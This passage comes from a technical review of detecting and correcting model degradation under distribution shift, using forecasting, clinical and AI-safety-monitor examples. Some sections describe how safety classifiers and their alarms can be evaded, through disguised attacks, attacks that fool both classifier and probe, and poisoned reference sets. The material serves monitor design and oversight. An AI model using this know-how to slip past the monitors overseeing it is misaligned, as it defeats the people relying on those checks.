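Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much depends on choosing the right assumption. Their main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening can drop because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also drop because a faulty database join records zeros for active customers, who are no more likely to cancel than before.

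The table shows the average error of two ways to estimate the model's new F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, and gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed, so it matches each new case with an old one and uses the old case's label.

| What happened | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
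|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method estimated F1 accurately when its own assumption held, but did worse than simply assuming F1 had not changed when the other method's assumption held instead. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming no change in F1.

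Leest and colleagues therefore record what happens inside the data pipeline and replay the changes on old labelled cases. If a customer's age is missing in 60% of the new data, they delete age at the same rate in the old data and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the new customers, using only features that the fault hasn't affected, and measure the model's performance on them. With missing data in the cancellation example, this combined method estimated AUROC with an average error of 0.055, compared with 0.151 for assuming no change and 0.071 for importance weighting. For F1 on a loan dataset with missing values, however, assuming no change had the smallest error.

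The replay also shows that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Leest and colleagues added faults to a twelve-week illustration. One failed join affected a substantial share of customers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed mapping of payment methods mattered more.

The method still assumes that the relation between true features and outcomes is stable for the customers it reweights. In week 8 of the illustration, cancellations nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance dropped sharply. The estimate missed the drop, which was unrelated to the added faults.

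Operators of AI monitors can test changes to their own systems in the same way. If a new release adds a system prompt or cuts long inputs, they can make the same change to stored labelled prompts and count the monitor's errors, much as Shire and Kim did with updated models. They can't replay a new kind of attack, because they have no labelled examples of it.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

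A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict whether the monitor is right. Faulkner and colleagues did this for three openly available safety classifiers on 13 public datasets, holding out one dataset at a time to simulate unfamiliar traffic. In the most successful variants, GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples from the other datasets, the new text and the classifier's decision, then predicted whether the decision was correct.

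| Safety classifier | Accuracy of trusting every decision | Accuracy of the best second model | Share of wrong decisions it found | Datasets on which it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.58 | 0.84 | 72% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.68 | 0.79 | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.69 | 0.83 | 62% | 9 of 13 |

The average gains are large, but the second model helped with Qwen3Guard on fewer than half of the datasets, and an operator without labels can't tell whether live traffic resembles those datasets. One reason not to have GPT-5.4 judge every prompt itself is cost, since a second model could check only a sample. When privacy rules kept the text from models as well, and the second model received only a scrambled binary fingerprint of it, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.1 points.

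Faulkner and colleagues found that some second models still ranked decisions usefully on unfamiliar data after their probabilities had become unreliable. Many of the monitors in earlier sections failed in the same way. Reviewers can use a ranking alone to choose which decisions to review, but to estimate the monitor's overall error rate they need probabilities that are right on average.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use two probes on a safety classifier's hidden states to estimate the probability that its decision is wrong. One probe handles cases that the classifier calls safe, and the other handles those it calls unsafe. Both were trained on labelled examples of the operator's policy. A running sum then raises an alarm when doubtful decisions become more frequent than before. This can reveal attacks that the classifier lets through, which don't appear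 in a count of blocked prompts.

Sandoval and Topcu tested their alarm on Llama Guard 3 by adding, one at a time, ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but in the median run the new category made up 11.5% of traffic by then. It is doubtful that the alarm would detect an attack in one prompt per thousand. Sandoval and Topcu also point out that the alarm can stay silent when performance changes but the frequency of doubtful decisions does not. An attack that fools both the classifier and the probe would change performance in this way.

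*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between models rather than testing for any change in the inputs, because such tests raise too many alarms about harmless shifts. The method provably detects deterioration, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as a rise in the model's average loss above its level under normal conditions, and limits the chance of a false alarm. Prediction-powered methods use a small sample of true labels to correct the errors in a much larger set of predicted labels. The operator therefore doesn't have to assume that the predicted labels are right, but must keep collecting true ones.

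## Which corrections carry over, and what do they cost?

Forecasters often repair a model before they know why it failed, by adding a recent error to the next forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry recall in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2026) that some economists in the 1960s mocked this practice as "con adjustments". Operators of AI systems have similar quick repairs. Most of these also correct for a shift in the mean, and they too have drawbacks.

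### Adding the last error

In the simplest case, a model forecasts a constant mean, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true mean then moves by $\delta$. Every later forecast misses by $\delta$ plus noise. An intercept correction adds the last error, $\delta+\varepsilon_t$, to the next forecast, so the next error becomes

$$(\delta+\varepsilon_{t+1})-(\delta+\varepsilon_t)=\varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t$$

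Correcting a forecast by the last error cancels the shift, but the new error contains two periods' noise and has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Without the correction, the mean squared error is $\delta^2+\sigma^2$. The correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

Averaging the last $m$ errors lowers the extra variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/m$. With four errors, a shift of half a standard deviation is enough to justify the correction, but the average takes four periods to absorb the whole shift. The table gives mean squared errors for a shift of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

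| Period being forecast | No correction | Last error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| First after the shift | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Fifth | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both corrections make the first forecast after the shift slightly worse, because they add noise from errors that came before it. If the forecaster would otherwise make eight more bad forecasts before re-estimating the model, permanently correcting by the last error improves each of those eight by 3 and worsens every other forecast by 1. The correction therefore helps on average only if shifts of this size occur more than once every 32 periods.

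### Differencing the model or repeating the last value

The equilibrium-correction model from earlier, whose forecasts return to a fixed mean $\theta$, gives another way to write the same correction. Adding the last error to its forecast gives

$$\big[\theta+\rho(y_t-\theta)\big]+\big[y_t-\theta-\rho(y_{t-1}-\theta)\big]=y_t+\rho\,(y_t-y_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the mean, so the forecast can't return to an outdated one. The same expression is also the forecast from the differenced model, in which the forecaster keeps the estimated $\rho$ but applies the equation to changes instead of levels.

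A cruder device doesn't use the model at all and forecasts that next year's growth will equal this year's. Economists call it the double-differenced device, because growth is already the difference of (log) GDP and the device assumes that the difference of growth will be zero. After the mean has moved to $\theta^*$, its error is

$$y_{t+1}-y_t=(1-\rho)(\theta^*-y_t)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The original model's average error stays at $(1-\rho)(\theta^*-\theta)$, as shown earlier. The device's error depends instead on the distance between the new mean and the latest outcome, which shrinks as growth moves towards $\theta^*$. After $k$ post-break outcomes, the average distance is $\rho^k(\theta^*-\theta)$, so the device's bias is $(1-\rho)\rho^k(\theta^*-\theta)$, which fades to zero as $k$ grows.

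In the earlier example, where average growth fell from 2.5% to 0.5% and $\rho$ was 0.5, the errors without noise are as follows.

| Year after the break | Original model | Differenced model | Double-differenced device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.06 |

All three forecast 2.5% for the first year, because every figure available to them dates from before the break.

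Clements and Hendry explain why such a naive rule can beat a carefully built model. The economy itself produced the latest growth figure, so the figure already includes the effects of every break and every variable the forecaster left out. It also includes the latest noise. The error variance is $2\sigma^2$ for the differenced model and $2\sigma^2/(1+\rho)$, or $1.33\sigma^2$ in this example, for the double-differenced device. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the differenced model only matches the original model after the shift, with a mean squared error of 2, because the 2-point shift in the mean biases the original model by only 1 point.

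### Smoothing, estimation windows and pooling

Forecasters can reduce the noise by replacing the latest value with an average of recent ones. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry compare multi-period forecasts based on the last growth rate with forecasts based on the average of the last four. The average gives much narrower intervals but adjusts more slowly. If the series is a random walk, in which every shock lasts, averaging is a mistake, and the calculated intervals are too narrow.

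Choosing an estimation window involves the same compromise. Suppose a forecaster estimates the mean from $k$ observations after a break and $v$ from before it. The estimate adds

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{v}{k+v}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k+v}$$

to the mean squared error. With four observations after the break and $\sigma=1$, using only those four adds 0.25. Including four older ones lowers this to 0.19 if the shift was 0.5, but raises it to 1.13 if the shift was 2. A little outdated data can therefore help after a small break, although the forecaster has to guess the size of the break from very few observations.

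Pooling means averaging the forecasts of several models. An equal average of the uncorrected forecast and the one corrected by the last error applies half the correction. With a shift of 2, its mean squared error is 1.25 when there is no break and 2.25 after one, compared with 1 and 5 for the uncorrected forecast, but the remaining half of the bias doesn't fade. In simulations that Castle and Hendry describe, an average of an econometric model, a robust device and a simple autoregression often came close to the lowest error for forecasts one step ahead. They advise removing very bad models before averaging.

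### Wages and prices in the 1980s

Intercept corrections are riskier in forecasts for several periods ahead, because repeating a correction each period also accumulates the noise in it. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated an equilibrium-correction model on data up to the end of 1979 and used it to forecast up to early 1993, a period in which the long-run relation between the three variables seems to have changed. They corrected each quarter's wage and price forecasts by adding either the last error or the average of the last four errors. The table gives root mean squared errors in per cent, calculated from their reported means and standard deviations.

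| Forecast | No correction | Last error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, 1 quarter ahead | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Wages, 4 quarters | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Wages, 12 quarters | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Prices, 1 quarter ahead | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Prices, 4 quarters | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Prices, 12 quarters | 7.4 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

Correcting by the last error and correcting by the average of four errors both improved forecasts one quarter ahead. Twelve quarters ahead, correcting by the last error brought the average error in prices from −5.5% to 0.5%, but it tripled the standard deviation from 5.0% to 15.2%, so a typical forecast was twice as far off. Averaging four errors did less harm but was still worse than leaving the price forecasts uncorrected.

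### Correct first, diagnose later

After one large error, a forecaster doesn't know whether it was an outlier, a step in the level, or the start of a new trend. Castle and colleagues propose correcting immediately and using the next error to help identify the cause. They tested the procedure on monthly UK price-level data from 2010 to March 2024.

Their model extends the latest trend in log prices. When a month's outcome differs significantly from the forecast, the forecaster adds a variable for that month alone, which absorbs the error and leaves the trend unchanged. If the cause was an outlier or a measurement error, the next forecast should be fine. If another large error with the same sign follows, the forecaster tests whether a step or a new trend can replace the one-month variables.

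In April 2021, prices came out about 0.7% above the forecast. The possible explanations imply quite different deviations from the old trend for May.

| Cause of the April error | Deviation in May |
|---|---|
| Outlier | 0% |
| Step in the price level | 0.7% |
| New trend that flattens (logarithmic) | 1.1% |
| New linear trend | 1.4% |

The logarithmic trend takes the values $\log 2$, $\log 3$ and so on after the break, so its May value is 1.58 times its April value. Castle and colleagues chose this trend because it made both one-month variables unnecessary. They then found a second break in autumn 2021, a third in April 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a fourth in October 2023, when price rises slowed.

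The forecasts between breaks were good, considering how little data they used. After the third break, the model forecast the price level up to September 2023 with a root mean squared error of 0.47%, even though it estimated the new trend's coefficient from a single observation. The annual inflation forecasts derived from these captured the peak and the first eight monthly falls. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that this success is partly arithmetic, because annual inflation falls when the previous year's high price rises drop out of the comparison.

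They produced all these forecasts after the event, so we can't tell from the study how well they would have chosen a model at the time. A formal test also rejected the long forecast as a whole, because it overpredicted prices from July 2023. The procedure gave no warning of any break, and each break caused at least one large error before the model adapted.

Simulations tested trend breaks of different sizes, with 10,000 samples for each size. When the monthly growth rate changed by at least four standard deviations of the noise, the variable for the first month after the break was significant in more than 90% of samples. For changes of two standard deviations, reaching that rate took two months. Adding a new trend when there was no break made the forecasts slightly worse.

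### When correcting the mean was the wrong repair

In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) found a case in which modelling shifts produced worse forecasts than ignoring them. They estimated a simple autoregression of monthly UK GDP on data from 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and used it to forecast January 2021 to June 2022. It fitted the past badly but forecast well. A second version, which added three variables for single months and four for steps in the level, fitted the lockdowns closely, with a standard error of 0.2%, but its forecasts were far worse.

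The first result arose because least squares pushes the estimated $\rho$ towards 1 when a model omits large shifts. An autoregression with $\rho=1$ and no constant forecasts that the last value will repeat, so the crude model had become a robust device by accident. The second version lost this protection and relied on its estimated mean and dynamics. Castle and colleagues suspect that the lockdowns had changed the dynamics too, though they also mention overfitting and an unlucky starting month. Their remedy is to multiply each step variable by last month's GDP, so that $\rho$ can change on the same date as the constant. They show algebraically that a step alone can reproduce the shift in the mean and still leave $\rho$ wrong.

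### Re-setting a threshold

Repeating the last value has no direct use for a monitor, because one prompt's score doesn't predict the next one's. Intercept correction does carry over, as a new threshold set to match the scores of benign prompts, as in the repairs after model updates. An operator who has prompts known to be benign can make this correction without knowing the monitor's recent mistakes.

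The operator pays in sampling error. If the threshold is the score that a share $\alpha$ of $n$ benign prompts reach, the true false-positive rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the standard error of the false-positive rate is 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the target. Halving it takes 4,000 prompts. For normally distributed scores, the error in the threshold is about 0.12 standard deviations of the benign scores. If the old threshold was exactly right before the break, re-setting it helps once the benign mean has moved by more than that. A forecaster who corrects by the last error needs a shift more than eight times as large for the correction to help, because it rests on one observation instead of a thousand.

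The comparison favours a new threshold even more if the old one also came from 1,000 prompts, because the old one then has sampling error too. A new threshold from a fresh sample of the same size is then no worse on average, even if nothing has shifted. Re-scoring the same stored prompts tends to reproduce the old sampling error but still removes the shift.

Operators can also pool thresholds by averaging the old one with the new one. If the old threshold was exactly right before the break, this helps only when the benign mean has moved by less than about 0.2 standard deviations.

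### Two estimators for label shift

Correcting a monitor's probabilities after a label shift requires a new constant, which depends on the new share of harmful prompts. Two standard methods estimate this share from unlabelled traffic, and both assume that harmful and benign prompts each look the same as before.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use only the classifier's decisions. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of old labelled cases that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigned to class $i$, and let $q_i$ be the share of new cases that it assigns to class $i$. The estimator solves

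$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j=q_i$$

for the weights $w_j$, which give each class's new frequency divided by its old one. With two classes, this is equivalent to the earlier formula based on the share of flagged prompts. The classifier can be poorly calibrated, but its decisions must differ enough between the classes for the equations to have a unique solution.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new base rate from the classifier's probabilities instead. Their method averages the probabilities over the new cases to get a first estimate, adjusts every probability to that estimate with Bayes' rule, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

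Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts gives each prompt a probability of harm of either 90% or 10%, and these probabilities are correct for the training mix. In new traffic, 20% of prompts get the high value, so the probabilities average 26%, which is the first estimate of the harmful share. The estimate falls to 18% after one adjustment and 15% after two, and it settles at 12.5%. Lipton's equations give 12.5% directly, because 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones get the high value, and $0.9\times0.125+0.1\times0.875=0.2$.

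Now suppose that half of the prompts are still harmful, but attackers have learned to disguise them, so only 30% of the harmful ones get the high value. Again, 20% of all prompts get it, and both estimators give a base rate of 12.5%. Adjusting the monitor to this figure lowers a 90% probability of harm to 56%, just as attacks become harder to recognise.

When attacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can also distort the estimated share of harmful prompts. Suppose one in a thousand prompts sent to the invented monitor from earlier sections is harmful. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 1.0% but it is really 1.3%, the estimated share is 0.4% instead of 0.1%. An error of that size is typical when the rate is estimated from 1,000 prompts.

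### Normalisation that removes a mean

Neural forecasting models can have a robust device built in. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced one in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. For each forecast, the method takes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the recent values $x$ in the input window, normalises the values, passes them through the network $g$, and reverses the normalisation at the end. Leaving out two learned constants, the forecast is

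$$\hat y=m+s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)$$

If every value in the window rises by $c$, the window mean $m$ also rises by $c$, the normalised values stay the same, and the forecast rises by $c$. A location shift that fills the whole window therefore causes no lasting bias. But like a moving average, the method adjusts gradually. With a twelve-month window, the mean has not moved at the moment of the break, and after three months it has moved by only a quarter of the shift.

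Normalising each window also removes the level of the series, as differencing does. A network that receives only normalised values can't distinguish unemployment near 12% from unemployment near 4% if the two windows have the same shape. If unemployment does return to a stable long-run mean, the network can't use that to forecast.

In a classifier, batch normalisation takes each new value of a feature, subtracts the feature's mean over the training data, and divides by its standard deviation over the same data. AdaBN re-estimates the mean and standard deviation on unlabelled data from the new conditions and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. If a feature rises by $d$ for every case, its re-estimated mean rises by $d$ too, and the two changes cancel.

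But re-centring also removes shifts in the mean caused by a change in the mix of classes. Suppose a monitor uses a single feature with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 4 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Developers centred it at 2, using equal numbers of both. Live traffic with 1% harmful prompts has a mean of 0.04. Re-centring on that traffic raises every score by 1.96, which increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 36% although neither class has changed.

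The same effect caused the extra false alarms when Shire and Kim re-estimated a probe's averages on live traffic. With a balanced set of prompts, the false-positive rate ended between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target, but with only benign prompts it overshot as badly as with live traffic. In eight of the nine cases in their first batch, using either live traffic or only benign prompts gave worse results than no repair. Normalisation thus needs both classes in their original proportions, while re-setting the threshold needs only benign prompts.

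### Clinical risk models

Hospitals have dealt with ageing classifiers for decades. A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient will, for example, die after surgery, and doctors later learn what happened. This allows researchers to compare updates of increasing complexity:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+b\times\text{old log-odds}$$

The simplest update, an intercept correction, estimates only $a$ and keeps $b=1$. The next also estimates $b$, which makes all predictions either more extreme or less extreme. Neither can improve the ranking, because cases with a higher old risk still get a higher new risk as long as $b$ is positive. Improving the ranking requires refitting the model's separate coefficients.

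A shift can be large, as it was for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. For *EuroSCORE II* (2012), Nashef, Roques and colleagues collected data on 22,381 patients in 154 hospitals in 2010. The logistic version of the original model, built on data from patients treated in 1995, predicted that 7.57% would die, but 3.9% did. An intercept correction of roughly −0.7, which halves everyone's odds, would have removed most of the gap. Nashef and colleagues refitted the model instead. In 5,553 patients held back for testing, the new version predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did.

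Few hospitals can collect that much data. With 1,000 patients and 40 deaths, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.16, small enough to detect a shift of 0.7 easily. With the same data, a model with twenty predictors would have only about two deaths per coefficient.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) tracked the decline year by year in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*. They built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each over the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. This growing overestimation was strongly linked to changes in the overall rate of kidney injury. The random forest and neural network stayed better calibrated than the regressions, and differences between the models were associated with changes in how the predictors related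 to the outcome.

In *A Nonparametric Updating Method to Correct Clinical Prediction Model Drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) designed a test that picks the simplest adequate update. On simulated patients, it generally recommended an intercept correction when only the outcome rate had changed and refitting when the predictors' effects had changed. The recommended updates were calibrated at least as well as more complex ones. On two models for veterans' hospitals, however, small samples led the test to choose simpler updates than later results would have justified. A recommendation for a simple update can therefore mean either that a simple update is enough or that there is too little data to show the need for a more complex one.

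### Damage that a correction leaves behind

Changing a constant, such as the threshold, cannot restore lost separation between harmful and benign scores. In the earlier case where the invented monitor's mean score on harmful prompts fell from 4 to 2, using benign prompts to reset the threshold would leave detection at 37%. To catch 95% of attacks again, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the monitor flagged 36% of benign prompts. Retraining can help if the hidden states still contain the information needed to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, but it requires labelled examples of the new attacks.

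Mixed causes are harder to correct because fixing one problem can expose another. Suppose benign scores rise by 0.5 and the harmful mean falls from 4 to 3. At the old threshold, the monitor flags 3.4% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. Resetting the threshold returns the false-positive rate to 1% but lowers detection to 57%. An operator who checks only false alarms would record this as a successful repair. Unlabelled scores can't resolve the problem in general. Shire and Kim cite a study of probes on vision-language models showing that no adjustment based only on such scores gives correct probabilities after every possible update.

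Re-setting also fails when the reference set differs from the traffic. If the stored prompts are all in English, with a mean score of 0, and half of the benign traffic is in other languages, with a mean of 0.5, the new threshold gives an overall false-positive rate of 2.2% instead of 1%. Adding a hundred thousand English prompts would make the threshold estimate more precise but would not correct this error. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The Base Case* found that re-setting restored the intended rate only if the benign inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. Outsiders can also corrupt a reference set if they can add cases to it. Keeping the set closed prevents this, but the set then becomes outdated as the traffic changes, so the operator has to find new benign cases from trusted sources.
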